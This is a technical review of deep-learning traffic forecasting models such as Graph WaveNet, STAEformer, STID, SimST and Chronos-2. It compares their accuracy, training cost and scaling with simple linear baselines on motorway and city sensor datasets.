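A map of driving distances may leave out useful links. Two sensors on different motorways can jam together every morning because both roads lead to the same business district. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling*, let the network learn its own adjacency matrix from the data. Each sensor gets two lists of ten learned numbers, one for its role as the source of a link and one for its role as the target. Stacking the lists gives the tables E₁ and E₂, and the matrix is:

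Ã = softmax(ReLU(E₁E₂ᵀ))

The score for a pair of sensors is the dot product of the first sensor's source list and the second's target list. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights in a row are positive and add up to 1. If sensor A's scores are 2, −1 and 0.5, they become 2, 0 and 0.5, and the weights are 0.74, 0.10 and 0.16. For METR-LA, the two tables hold 4,140 numbers, about a tenth as many as a full table of pairs.

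The softmax that follows ReLU gives a zero score a positive weight, so ReLU does not eliminate weak connections, although Wu and colleagues write that it does. In a METR-LA row with one score of 2 and 206 zeros, the strong link would get 3.5% of the weight and each of the others about 0.5%. The learned matrix therefore links every sensor to every other, which affects the amount of computation later.

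Each graph layer adds together three sums like the one in DCRNN: one along the direction of travel, one against it, and one over the learned matrix. The researchers trained versions with different combinations. The 12-step MAE on METR-LA was 3.58 mph without any links, 3.08 with the road map in both directions, 3.10 with the learned matrix alone and 3.04 with all three sums. Links between sensors clearly helped, and those the network learned without a map were nearly as useful as the map's.

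For the time dimension, Graph WaveNet borrows the *dilated causal convolution* from WaveNet, a network for generating audio. A convolution slides a short list of weights f along the series. Dilation d makes it skip readings, and causal means that it uses only the present and the past:

y(t) = Σ f(s) x(t − d × s), for s from 0 to S−1

S is the number of weights, which is 2 in this network. Suppose the trained weights are 1 and −1. In the flow example from the previous section, d = 1 gives 260 − 246 = 14, the change over the last five minutes, and d = 2 gives 260 − 232 = 28, the change over the last ten. Graph WaveNet stacks eight such layers, whose dilations alternate between 1 and 2, starting with 1. Each layer reaches further back by its dilation, so the output of the last layer can draw on 13 readings, one more than the 12 in the input window.

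Each layer computes two convolutions. It applies tanh to one and a sigmoid (σ) to the other, then multiplies the results, so the sigmoid output acts as a gate between 0 and 1. A graph layer follows each pair, so the early layers mix neighbours' short-term changes and the later ones mix trends over most of the hour. The model can process all 12 time steps in parallel, whereas a recurrent network has to compute each state before the next.

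The learned matrix is the same at 3 a.m. and in rush hour. Later models such as DGCRN and D²STGNN recompute the links at each time step, which takes considerably more memory. The simpler design is still used as a starting point. *Embedding spatial context in urban traffic forecasting with contrastive pre-training* (2025) adds a pre-training stage to Graph WaveNet, which it describes as ubiquitous among benchmarks.

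### Attention and STAEformer

Attention computes the weights between items afresh for every forecast. Each item, such as one sensor at one time, starts as a list of numbers Z. Three learned tables turn Z into a query Q, a key K and a value V. The new list for each item is a weighted average of all the values:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of the lists, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores moderate. If sensor A's query gives scores of 1, 2 and 0 with the keys of A, B and C, the weights are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and A's new list is mostly B's value. Since the queries and keys depend on current readings, the weight on B can be large when B is jammed and small when it isn't. Attention alone doesn't account for order or place, so the input has to include both.

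In *STAEformer*, Liu and colleagues kept the attention layers standard and put their effort into the input. For each of the 12 time steps and each sensor, they joined four lists:

- 24 numbers computed from the reading
- 24 learned numbers for the time of day, one list for each of the 288 slots
- 24 learned numbers for the day of the week
- 80 learned numbers for this sensor at this position in the input window

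The fourth list is called the *spatio-temporal adaptive embedding*. Each sensor has 12 of these lists, one for each reading in the window, from oldest to newest. They are the same in every window, whatever the time of day. On METR-LA they amount to about 199,000 learned numbers.

The result is 152 numbers for each sensor and time step. Three attention layers compare each sensor's 12 time steps with one another, and then three more compare all the sensors at each time step. A final layer turns each sensor's 1,824 numbers (12 × 152) into 12 forecasts. The model does not use a map of the road network.

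On PEMS04, the full model had an MAE of 18.22 vehicles. Removing attention over time raised it to 18.50, and removing the time-of-day and day-of-week lists raised it to 18.92. The MAE rose to 21.63 without the adaptive embedding and to 25.17 without any attention. Attention over an hour of readings from one sensor therefore contributed little. Most of the gain came from telling sensors apart and comparing them with each other.

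### STID and SimST: identity without a graph

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal Identity*, started from the problem that shared weights create. They showed pairs of sensors on a traffic dataset whose last hours looked almost the same and whose next hours differed, and the same for one sensor at two different times. No network that receives only the last hour can forecast both members of such a pair correctly. Their model, STID, adds the missing information directly. For sensor i at time t:

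Z = [FC(last 12 readings), Eᵢ, T(time of day), D(day of week)]

FC is a single layer of weights that turns the 12 readings into 32 numbers. Each of the other three entries is also a list of 32 numbers, looked up in a learned table. For PEMS04, the tables hold 307 lists for sensors, 288 for times of day and 7 for days of the week, a total of 19,264 learned numbers. The four lists are joined into one list of 128 numbers, which goes through three blocks. Each block has two ordinary layers, whose result is added to the block's input. A last layer returns all 12 forecasts.

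STID resembles the historical average plus regression, with learned tables in place of the weekly averages. Both are limited because they forecast each sensor without using its neighbours' current readings. When Shao and colleagues removed one table at a time on PEMS04, removing the sensor identity table raised the error most.

Martin and colleagues found the same need in simulations. Models with shared weights lost accuracy when the simulated sensors differed in how strongly each depended on its own past. Giving T-GCN only two extra numbers per sensor, one to scale its final state and one to shift it, raised the average share of the possible gain from 61% to 90%.

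*Do We Really Need Graph Neural Networks for Traffic Forecasting?* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimST, which adds neighbours to this approach without a graph network. It uses the neighbours' readings, prepared in advance, as extra input columns. For a sensor in METR-LA, each time step has nine columns: the sensor's own reading, the readings of its three closest neighbours in each direction, and the average of all its direct neighbours in each direction. A GRU, a WaveNet-style convolution or an attention network then processes the 12 steps. The model joins the result to a learned list of 20 numbers for the sensor and turns both into 12 forecasts. Unlike STID, it has no separate table for time slots.

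The learned lists described the kind of place where each sensor stands. For a Los Angeles sensor at the junction of two motorways, the most similar lists belonged to two nearby sensors and two distant ones that were also at junctions.

SimST treats each sensor separately, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of sensors. This also lets it train on batches of 1,024 histories drawn at random from any sensor and any time. Graph models usually train on batches of 64 windows, each with every sensor in it. On PEMS07 that makes 56,512 sensor histories per batch, and all the sensors' readings for a given hour always appear in the same batch. The researchers found that without random sampling, SimST was less accurate than the best graph models.

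SimST's headline speed-up of 39 times is relative to STGNCDE, one of the slowest graph models. The fastest version of SimST made forecasts 3.3 to 5.7 times as fast as Graph WaveNet. In *Reinventing Node-Centric Traffic Forecasting for Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, the later version of the same work, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that methods handling one sensor at a time had generally been faster but less accurate than graph models, and present SimST as a way to close the gap.

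### Training

Training begins with random weights. The computer forecasts a batch of past windows, measures the error with a formula called the loss, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the training windows is an epoch. Wu and colleagues and the STID paper use the mean absolute error over all sensors and future steps, which in training is called L1 loss.

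L1 loss pushes the forecast toward the true value equally hard whatever the size of the error. A forecast of 60 mph is pushed down as hard when the true speed is 59 as when it is 28. With squared error, the push would be 32 times as strong in the second case. L1 loss therefore keeps rare jams and faulty readings from dominating the training. It also leads the model to forecast the median, which leaves out jams that are less likely than not. Missing readings need to be left out of both the loss and the test score, as they are in Wu and colleagues' work.

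**Step by step or all at once.** DCRNN produces its 12 forecasts one after another, and each goes into the next. In training, the true reading is available, so the decoder can receive that instead of its own forecast. It then learns to continue from perfect inputs and has no practice with its own mistakes, which accumulate over the 12 steps in real use. Li and colleagues dealt with this through *scheduled sampling*. At training iteration i, the decoder receives the true reading with this probability, and otherwise its own forecast:

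ε = τ / (τ + exp(i/τ)), with τ = 3,000

The probability of giving the model the true value is almost 100% at the start and still 95% after 15,000 iterations. It falls to 50% at about 24,000 iterations and to 12% at 30,000. With batches of 64 windows, METR-LA has about 375 iterations per epoch, so the probability would reach 50% at around epoch 64. The gradual change matters, because a version that always received its own forecasts during training did much worse than the others.

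Graph WaveNet, STAEformer, STID and SimST avoid the issue by returning all 12 forecasts together, so no forecast is fed back as input and the model works the same way in training and in use. Their last layer has separate weights for each horizon, much as the linear baselines have a separate regression for each. This approach is also faster. On METR-LA's validation data, Wu and colleagues measured 2.3 seconds for Graph WaveNet and 18.7 for DCRNN. However, a network trained to return 12 steps can't return 18 without new training, while a step-by-step decoder can continue past 12.

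**Early stopping.** A network with hundreds of thousands of weights can eventually memorise quirks of its training weeks, so its training error keeps falling while its error on other days starts to rise. Researchers check the error on the validation data after every epoch and stop when it has not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience. If the best validation error comes at epoch 41 and the patience is 30, training ends at epoch 71 and the researcher normally keeps the weights from epoch 41. STAEformer has a patience of 30, and SimST has a patience of 20 and a limit of 150 epochs. Most of these models also reduce the step size during training. DCRNN divides the step size by ten every ten epochs from the twentieth. Early stopping effectively makes the validation period part of the training, so only the untouched test period gives a fair measure of error.

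### Cost as sensors multiply

Attention across sensors and learned adjacency matrices both involve every pair of sensors, so doubling the sensors quadruples that part of the work. For the 8,600 sensors in LargeST, one attention table has 74 million entries. STAEformer needs 48 such tables per layer, one for each combination of 12 time steps and four parallel sets of weights, or 3.6 billion entries. At the usual four bytes each, these take up 14 gigabytes per layer for a single input window.

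In *LargeST*, Liu and colleagues trained ten networks on the same year of data with increasing numbers of sensors, using one 48 GB graphics processor. These are the training times for five of the networks, in seconds per epoch. STGCN, by Yu, Yin and Zhu, combines a road graph with ordinary convolutions.

| Sensors | LSTM | STGCN | Graph WaveNet | DCRNN | D²STGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 716 | 22 | 57 | 96 | 865 | 564 |
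| 2,352 | 113 | 200 | 484 | 1,819 | 5,748 |
| 3,834 | 186 | 344 | 1,029 | 2,588 | 5,602 |
| 8,600 | 408 | 627 | 4,096 | 4,995 | Out of memory |

The largest sensor network has 12 times as many sensors as the smallest. Between the two, the time per epoch grows 11-fold for STGCN, which uses only the road map, and 43-fold for Graph WaveNet, which also needs smaller batches at the largest size. D²STGNN fit into memory for 3,834 sensors only after the researchers removed some of its layers. On the full set, five of the ten models would not run even with four windows per batch. Full training on that set took 18 hours for STGCN, 129 for Graph WaveNet and 163 for DCRNN.

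Models that treat sensors separately, such as STID, train much faster. On the 883 sensors of PEMS07, Shao and colleagues measured 14 seconds per epoch for STID, 171 for Graph WaveNet and 511 for DCRNN. Once trained, any of these models forecasts quickly enough for a live service on a few hundred sensors. Training time matters most to an operator with thousands of sensors who wants to retrain every month.

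### Pre-trained models: Chronos-2

All the models above start from random weights and train on the roads they will forecast. A pre-trained time-series model has already trained on a large collection of series, and forecasters apply it to a road without changing its weights. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon model of this kind with 120 million weights. It accepts up to 8,192 past readings per series and forecasts up to 1,024 steps ahead.

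Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues gave the model a week of past readings from each sensor, or 2,016 readings at five-minute intervals. They chose a week to include the weekly cycle without making the computation too heavy.

1. The model normalises each series with the mean and standard deviation of its own past, then applies the function sinh⁻¹, which compresses extreme values. On a road with a mean of 58 mph and a standard deviation of 10, a speed of 18 mph is 4 standard deviations below the mean and becomes −2.1.
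2. It adds a time index and a marker for whether each value is present. A forecaster who flags the false zeros in METR-LA as missing can therefore keep them from looking like stationary traffic.
3. It cuts each series into short stretches called patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. If a patch holds 16 readings, the week becomes 126 patches. The future steps also enter as patches, with their values blank.
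4. Layers of time attention, which compare the patches of one series, alternate with layers of group attention, which compare different series in the same patch of time.
5. A final layer converts the future patches into forecasts, all in one pass.

Group attention lets a model relate sensors to one another, as the road graph does in DCRNN, but without a map. The forecaster only specifies which series belong together, for example all the sensors in a city. The series in a group have no order, so the model must infer from the week's readings that slow traffic at one sensor tends to precede slow traffic at another. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues suggest that an explicit adjacency matrix might help where links between places are complex, as in Los Angeles.

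A model can make such inferences only if its training included linked series, and large collections of them are scarce. Ansari and colleagues therefore generated artificial ones by combining single artificial series, sometimes at the same moment and sometimes with delays so that one series drove another a few steps later. In a later, extended version of the paper, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) found that group attention raised the average skill over a simple seasonal baseline by 4.1 percentage points across 100 forecasting tasks from many fields.

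Chronos-2 returns 21 quantiles for each sensor and step: 1%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%, and then 99%. The 10% quantile is the speed that the true reading should fall below one time in ten. For METR-LA, one hour's forecast has 52,164 numbers instead of 2,484. Training uses a lopsided version of the absolute error. For quantile q and forecast z, the loss is:

- q × (y − z) if the true value y is above z
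- (1 − q) × (z − y) if it is below

For the 10% quantile and a forecast of 40 mph, a true speed of 60 mph gives a loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and a true speed of 20 mph gives a loss of 0.9 × 20 = 18. The loss is lowest when a tenth of true values fall below the forecast. At the 50% quantile, errors of the same size get the same loss in either direction, which makes it equivalent to L1 loss. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues use that median as the single forecast. The quantiles describe each sensor and step separately. Adding up the slow cases for every segment of a route would overstate the risk of a slow trip, because the segments are rarely all at their worst together.

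The model also accepts inputs whose future values are known, such as holidays and planned events, which the standard traffic task leaves out. Ansari and colleagues report that it forecasts about 300 series per second on a mid-range graphics processor, with roughly a week of five-minute readings as input. At that rate, forecasting all 8,600 LargeST sensors would take about half a minute, well within the five minutes before the next readings arrive.

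Even if a pre-trained model gets no further training on the target roads, its pre-training data may already include them. Chronos-2 was pre-trained on real as well as artificial series, so a test on a well-known public dataset is a fair test on unseen roads only if the pre-training data contained neither that dataset nor the same roads in another file.

### Correcting a linear forecast

A residual model splits the job in two. A simple method makes a first forecast, and a network learns to predict that method's error. The historical average plus regression already has this form, with a linear regression as the second stage. Martin and colleagues put a network there instead:

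ŷ(t+h) = ŷ_linear(t+h) + ê(t+h)

Their first stage for traffic is the autoregression on 12 past readings with time-of-day terms, fitted separately for each sensor and horizon. The network takes the errors this stage made over the input window and outputs the correction ê. In the earlier example, the linear forecast for 7:30 was 318 vehicles. If recent linear forecasts have been about 10 too high and the network predicts that the gap will shrink to 8, the combined forecast is 310.

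The researchers suspected that graph networks are poor at extracting simple linear patterns that differ from sensor to sensor. The first stage fits those patterns, and the second-stage graph network models what remains. It can also use errors at neighbouring sensors to correct a sensor's forecast. A downstream speed 15 mph below its linear forecast is a much clearer sign of trouble than the raw speed, because the forecast already accounts for the usual rush-hour slowdown.

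Two graph networks, Graph WaveNet and GConvGRU (a GRU with graph convolutions), were tried as correctors. With Graph WaveNet as the corrector, errors were 1% to 5% below the published figures for Graph WaveNet alone on the four PEMS flow datasets, and slightly above them on the two speed datasets. The published figures come from another team's runs, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

The correcting network can receive only errors for times that have already passed. At 7:00, for example, the error of the hour-ahead forecast made at 6:30 isn't known yet, because that forecast is for 7:30. The network also trains on errors from the same weeks that the linear stage was fitted to, which are usually smaller than the errors on new days. The difference is negligible for a regression with a dozen or so weights and about 24,000 training windows, as on METR-LA. With a flexible first stage,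 such as another large network, the difference could be big enough to leave the correcting network poorly trained for the errors it receives in use.

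## Comparing learned models with simple baselines

How far a learned model leads depends heavily on the baseline. STG-NCDE, a 2022 graph model that describes traffic with continuous-time equations, has an MAE of 19.21 vehicles per five minutes on PEMS04, averaged over the next hour. Its skill against three simple methods ranges from 55% to 4%:

| Baseline | Baseline's MAE | Skill of STG-NCDE |
|---|---|---|
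| Historical inertia (copies the last hour) | 42.35 | 55% |
| Historical average | 26.26 | 27% |
| Historical average plus regression | 20.03 | 4% |

The protocols match closely enough for these comparisons. For both of the lower rows, Rodrigues reran STG-NCDE's own code and kept its split, its 12 input steps and its average over 12 output steps. The baselines had slightly more data, because the weekly averages came from 47 days and the network's weights from the first 35. The historical inertia figure comes from the STAEformer paper, which used other scoring code, but its error is twice as large, so no plausible difference in scoring would change the comparison. STG-NCDE beats the historical average plus regression by about 5% on RMSE and MAPE.

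Rodrigues also listed errors for 16 other networks on PEMS04, mostly copied from the STG-NCDE paper. The historical average plus regression beat 14 of the 17 networks, but this overstates the baseline's strength because some of the copied errors come from poor runs. For example, the list gives Graph WaveNet an error of 24.89, whereas Shao and colleagues got 18.80 from the same model. All seven networks that Martin and colleagues quote from Shao's runs beat the baseline's error of 20.03, by margins from 2% for DCRNN to 9% for D²STGNN. STAEformer's error of 18.22 is also 9% below the baseline's. On this dataset, then, a well-run network has an error 2% to 9% lower than a regression that takes seconds to fit.

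The label "historical average" can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues' SimST paper gives it an MAE of 38.03 on PEMS04, which would raise STG-NCDE's skill to 49%. The figure for METR-LA, 4.16 mph, is close to that of a true weekly average, so the row probably mixes two methods. The row's RMSE and MAPE for PEMS08 are also identical to those for PEMS04, which looks like a copying error.

### The 2026 audit

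In an August 2026 audit, Martin and colleagues compared linear and learned models on six datasets. The errors below are MAEs averaged over the hour, in mph for METR-LA and PEMS-BAY and in vehicles for the other four. They ran the regressions, the LSTM and the corrected model themselves, and took the other three rows from Shao and colleagues.

| Model | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY | PEMS03 | PEMS04 | PEMS07 | PEMS08 |
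|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, 12 readings | 4.10 | 2.25 | 21.60 | 27.79 | 31.54 | 22.42 |
| Autoregression with time of day | 3.75 | 2.07 | 17.08 | 22.01 | 24.52 | 17.90 |
| LSTM | 3.38 | 1.73 | 16.40 | 20.64 | 22.92 | 16.85 |
| STID | 3.12 | 1.56 | 15.33 | 18.35 | 19.61 | 14.21 |
| Graph WaveNet | 3.03 | 1.59 | 14.59 | 18.80 | 20.44 | 14.67 |
| D²STGNN | 2.88 | 1.52 | 14.63 | 18.32 | 19.49 | 14.10 |
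| Graph WaveNet correcting the autoregression | 3.06 | 1.60 | 14.38 | 18.46 | 20.21 | 13.95 |

On METR-LA, adding the time of day to the regression reduces the error by 0.35 mph, replacing the regression with an LSTM reduces it by another 0.37, and moving to Graph WaveNet, which links the sensors, reduces it by 0.35 more. This comparison probably underestimates the gain from the LSTM and overestimates the further gain from Graph WaveNet, because the audit's LSTM has a hidden state of only 8 numbers (DCRNN has 64 per sensor in each layer). Martin and colleagues kept it small so that differences in model size wouldn't affect the comparison.

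The researchers put the gap between linear models and graph models on traffic data at 15% to 35%. That agrees with the table, where the autoregression with time of day has an error 19% higher than the best network's on PEMS03 and 36% higher on PEMS-BAY. On the audit's other datasets, such as weekly chickenpox cases and visits to Wikipedia pages, graph models improved on linear ones by only about 5%, so traffic is one of the better cases for graph models. The researchers suggest that this is because traffic sensors behave alike, which suits a network that shares its weights across sensors. They tested the idea by regressing the gap on four properties of each dataset, which explained 83% of the variation, or 59% after adjustment for the number of properties. Those two percentages imply only about eight data points, too few to be strong evidence for the idea.

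The audit's linear models also don't use the day of the week as an input. On PEMS04, the historical average plus regression, which does use it, beats the audit's LSTM and has a 9% gap to D²STGNN, compared with 20% for the linear models. A linear baseline with weekly information would probably narrow the gap on the other flow datasets too.

Using Graph WaveNet to correct a linear forecast, as described in the previous section, lowered its error on all four flow datasets. In Martin and colleagues' results, the corrected graph models beat the others only on PEMS03 and PEMS08, although they write that these models consistently win, even against models with day-of-week inputs. D²STGNN and STID both beat the corrected model by less than 1% on PEMS04 and by 3% to 4% on PEMS07. The corrected model has no day-of-week input, so adding one might lower its error further.

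### What the graph adds

STID and D²STGNN are the most useful pair for judging how much links between sensors improve forecasts. Both use the time of day, the day of the week and the sensor's identity, but only D²STGNN uses readings from other sensors. STID's error is higher than D²STGNN's by 0.2% on PEMS04, 0.6% on PEMS07, 0.8% on PEMS08, 3% on PEMS-BAY, 5% on PEMS03 and 8% on METR-LA.

The flow datasets have too few links to be a good test of whether links help. But PEMS-BAY has as many links per sensor as METR-LA and shows only a 3% difference, so the number of links doesn't fully explain the results.

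These differences are much smaller than the one Wu and colleagues found when they removed the links between sensors from Graph WaveNet, which raised its METR-LA error from 3.04 to 3.58 mph. Removing the links also removed the network's only way of telling sensors apart. STID has no links, but it has a learned list of numbers for each sensor, and its error is 3.12 mph. Most of the increase in Graph WaveNet's error therefore probably came from losing the ability to tell sensors apart, rather than from losing information about neighbouring sensors.

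Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with SimST, which replaces the graph network with a few extra input columns for neighbours' readings. Its best version for flow, built on a GRU, had these errors next to Graph WaveNet's:

| | PEMS04 | PEMS07 | PEMS08 | PEMS-BAY | METR-LA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimST with GRU | 19.19 | 20.14 | 14.99 | 1.57 | 3.16 |
| Graph WaveNet | 19.33 | 20.65 | 14.98 | 1.58 | 3.06 |

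SimST is level with or slightly ahead of Graph WaveNet on every dataset except METR-LA, where it trails by 3%. This comparison uses published errors for Graph WaveNet where they existed. Against Shao and colleagues' run of Graph WaveNet, SimST would trail by 2% on PEMS04 and 4% on METR-LA.

The researchers then removed SimST's parts one at a time. Removing the learned sensor lists raised the error sharply on both PEMS04 and METR-LA. Removing the neighbours' readings hardly changed the error on PEMS04 but raised it more on METR-LA. On the two speed datasets, accuracy improved as the number of neighbours in each direction grew from zero to three, then got worse at four, which suggests overfitting.

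SimST and STID show that a forecaster can drop the graph network and lose little accuracy on average. SimST still uses neighbours' readings, so these results don't show that those readings are useless. Hour-averaged scores are also an insensitive test of the links between sensors, which help most during rare, sudden changes of speed.

### A pre-trained model with no training on the road

In February 2026, Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues applied Chronos-2 to ten transport datasets without changing its weights. They ranked it first on nine, including those for shared bicycles and electric-vehicle charging. For the six road datasets with MAE scores, they report how much it reduced error relative to the historical average and to the best network in their comparison. The middle column below adds the reduction relative to the stronger baseline, calculated from the errors reported in the same study.

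| Dataset | Against historical average | Against historical average plus regression | Against best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS04 (flow) | 28% | 6% | 2% |
| PEMS-BAY (speed) | 24% | 12% | 6% |
| PeMSD7(M) (Californian speeds) | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| Urban1 (South Korean speeds) | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| SZ-taxi (Shenzhen taxi speeds) | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| METR-LA (speed) | −13% | −17% | −31% |

The PEMS04 row is an average over the hour. The other rows use the longest horizon in each test, which is 45 minutes for PeMSD7(M) and an hour for the rest.

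The right-hand column is the least reliable, because its "best network" is only the best of those in an older comparison. On SZ-taxi it is T-GCN, which the historical average plus regression had already beaten by 24%. On PEMS04 it is STG-NCDE. Chronos-2's error of 18.83 is 2% below STG-NCDE's, but STID, D²STGNN and STAEformer have lower errors, between 18.22 and 18.35. Chronos-2 still comes within about 3% of the best models without any training on those roads, which is a strong result for an operator with new detectors and a short archive.

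Chronos-2's 80% ranges were too narrow on every road dataset, though only slightly on most. Coverage was between 77% and 80% on PEMS04, PEMS-BAY, PeMSD7(M), Urban1 and the Seattle loop data, but 71% on METR-LA and 63% on SZ-taxi. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues suspect that frequent zeros make SZ-taxi hard to calibrate. They compared Chronos-2's ranges with other models' only on charging-station data, where its ranges were much narrower at similar coverage. On PEMS04 the ranges averaged 58 vehicles wide, but without a simple baseline for roads, readers can't tell whether that is narrow or wide. A historical average plus regression, with a range taken from its own past errors, would be easy to add.

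### A week of context

Chronos-2 used the past week of readings for each forecast, while most of the networks used the past hour. The networks had also trained on weeks of earlier data from the same roads, which makes the comparison less uneven. Chronos-2 still has a clear advantage because its week of readings always ends at the moment of the forecast. It can therefore adjust to a recent change in traffic levels, whereas a network's weights stay fixed after training.

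The *GAS-PFN* tests show how much a week of input matters, because they gave every model only 90 minutes of unbroken recent readings. Chronos-2's MAE on PEMS04, averaged over the next hour, was 31.26 with this shorter input and 18.83 with a week. The 90-minute result is worse than both the plain historical average (26.26) and the audit's autoregression on 12 readings (27.79). On PEMS-BAY, its hour-averaged error with 90 minutes of input was 2.24 mph. That is higher than the 1.95 mph it had with a week of input when forecasting a full hour ahead, the hardest step. The two teams use different scoring code, but that is unlikely to explain a 66% difference on PEMS04.

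Most of Chronos-2's success on roads therefore depends on seeing the weekly cycle. Giving it a week of input is fair in practice, since any operator has last week's readings. But the historical average plus regression also uses the weekly cycle, so it is a better comparison than a network given an hour of input. A trained network given the same week of input would be better still.

### Whether the test data were in the pre-training data

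Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues describe their datasets as outside Chronos-2's domain but report no check against its pre-training data. Ansari and colleagues took the real series in that data from two existing collections, one built for the original Chronos model and one for the forecasting benchmark GIFT-Eval. They list Q-Traffic, a set of road speeds, among the pre-training datasets, so the model has trained on some traffic data. Similar collections contain the standard benchmarks. The training data of *KairosAgent* (2026), another time-series system, include PEMS03, PEMS04, PEMS07, PEMS08 and PEMS-BAY, as well as Los-Loop, a set of detector readings from Los Angeles.

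Graser (2025), in *Timeseries Foundation Models for Mobility*, raised the same concern after testing TimeGPT, another pre-trained model, on shared-bicycle data. TimeGPT's hour-ahead RMSE was 21% lower than that of an automatically fitted ARIMA model on a much-studied New York dataset, but 3% higher on a little-used one from Vienna. This could have happened because TimeGPT's training data included the New York test data, or because the cities really differ. Graser suspects that Vienna's bicycle counts depend on irregular restocking.

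Chronos-2's results give some evidence against memorisation. The model did worst on METR-LA, which is one of the two most widely used traffic datasets and so a likely candidate for any pre-training collection. This doesn't rule out memorisation of the other datasets. A clean test would be easy to run, because California's PeMS system keeps collecting data. Ansari and colleagues published Chronos-2 in October 2025, so its pre-training can't have included readings from 2026.

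### Why Chronos-2 fails on METR-LA

On METR-LA, Chronos-2's hour-ahead MAE was 4.72 mph, compared with 3.60 for DCRNN. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues suspect the cause is the complex interaction between Los Angeles roads, which the model has no map of. Links between sensors matter more on METR-LA than on the other five datasets in the audit. But the historical average plus regression scored 4.02 there, and the plain historical average 4.19. Neither method uses information from neighbouring sensors, so the lack of a map can't be why Chronos-2 did worse than them.

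The zeros that mark missing readings may also help explain why Chronos-2 did worse on METR-LA, which has many of them, than on PEMS-BAY, which has almost none. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues list the range of METR-LA speeds as 0 to 70 mph and mention excluding zeros only when they calculate MAPE. If the zeros stayed in the week of context, missing readings looked the same as stopped traffic in the model's input. A network trained on METR-LA learns to handle these zeros in its input, and a masked loss excludes them from its training targets.

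The published scores put a rough limit on how much false zeros could have worsened Chronos-2's results. A false zero that leads to a bad forecast, or that is scored as a true speed, typically produces an error of about 60 mph. Errors that large raise RMSE far more than MAE, yet Chronos-2's RMSE was only 5% higher than DCRNN's (7.98 against 7.59), while its MAE was 31% higher. If the two models were otherwise equally accurate, 60 mph errors could make up only 0.17% of Chronos-2's forecasts and would explain 0.1 mph of the 1.12 mph gap in MAE. On the more generous assumption that Chronos-2's RMSE would otherwise have been 20% lower than DCRNN's, as it was on PEMS-BAY, such errors could make up about 0.75% of forecasts and explain 0.45 mph, or two fifths of the gap.

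Zeros also distort the mean and standard deviation that Chronos-2 uses to scale each series, which might cause small errors everywhere. Gaps in the input clearly harm other models. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* tested models on PEMS04 and PEMS08 with 0% to 35% of the input readings missing. Averaged over that range, DCRNN's error was 1.91 times its normal level, and even the most robust model had 1.78 times its normal error on PEMS04 and 1.48 times on PEMS08.

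The larger problem may be that the model was given only one week of context. A week contains one example of each weekday and time, whereas the historical average uses about 13. According to *SIMBAD*, the same hour a week earlier is a much poorer guide on METR-LA than on PEMS04, so a single example is less useful there. This would explain why the model did worse than even the plain historical average. Chronos-2 can take about four weeks of five-minute readings. Rerunning METR-LA with that much context, and separately with the zeros marked as missing, would show how much each problem matters.

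### Thousands of motorway sensors

LargeST tests whether the gains survive on a larger network. The errors that Liu and colleagues measured there aren't comparable with those above, because they are averages over three hours in 15-minute steps. These are the MAEs, in vehicles:

| Model | San Diego (716 sensors) | Bay Area (2,352) | Los Angeles (3,834) | All California (8,600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
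| Persistence | 60.79 | 56.44 | 59.58 | 54.10 |
| LSTM | 26.73 | 27.88 | 28.12 | 26.95 |
| STGCN | 20.35 | 23.03 | 22.48 | 21.48 |
| Graph WaveNet | 18.12 | 20.78 | 21.23 | 21.08 |
| AGCRN | 18.43 | 20.55 | 20.61 | Out of memory |
| STGODE | 19.52 | 21.86 | 22.02 | 20.72 |
| D²STGNN | 17.38 | 20.71 | 22.35 | Out of memory |

AGCRN learns its own links between sensors, and STGODE uses continuous-time equations.

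On LargeST, Graph WaveNet's error is 22% to 32% below the LSTM's, compared with 10% below on METR-LA. LargeST's sensor graphs are denser, with 23 to 26 links per sensor, and forecasts up to three hours ahead leave more room for improvement. But this LSTM has no learned vector for each sensor, so part of the lead probably comes from Graph WaveNet being able to tell sensors apart, as on the smaller datasets.

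Using a graph model matters more than choosing a particular one. D²STGNN is best in San Diego, AGCRN in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, and STGODE across California, but Graph WaveNet, from 2019, is within about 4% of the best model in all four cases. Larger models can also do worse than smaller ones. On the Los Angeles subset, ASTGCN, an attention-based graph model, has 59 million weights and an MAE of 28.44, slightly worse than an LSTM with 98,000 weights.

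The comparison has no baseline with a weekly pattern. The best network's skill against persistence is 71% in San Diego, but persistence is very easy to beat over three hours. The historical average doesn't get worse as the horizon grows, so it would be a far stronger baseline here. Without it, we can't tell from these results how much the networks improve on a good simple method.

### City streets

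Neural networks have a smaller lead over a linear model on streets. Velikonivtsev and colleagues compared naive methods, a linear model and graph models on their two city datasets. The figures are MAEs in each dataset's own units.

| Model | Volume, larger city | Speed, larger city | Volume, smaller city | Speed, smaller city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 2.64 | 4.58 | 0.96 | 4.24 |
| Same time last week | 2.54 | 5.70 | 0.93 | 5.48 |
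| Linear model | 2.28 | 4.23 | 0.81 | 3.95 |
| Graph WaveNet | 2.37 | 4.52 | 0.79 | 4.20 |
| DCRNN | 2.21 | 3.99 | 0.77 | 3.70 |
| GNN-Mean | 2.04 | 3.75 | 0.74 | 3.40 |

DCRNN's error is 3% to 6% lower than the linear model's. Graph WaveNet, one of the strongest models on motorways, does worse than the linear model on three of the four tasks, so good motorway scores evidently don't guarantee good results on streets.

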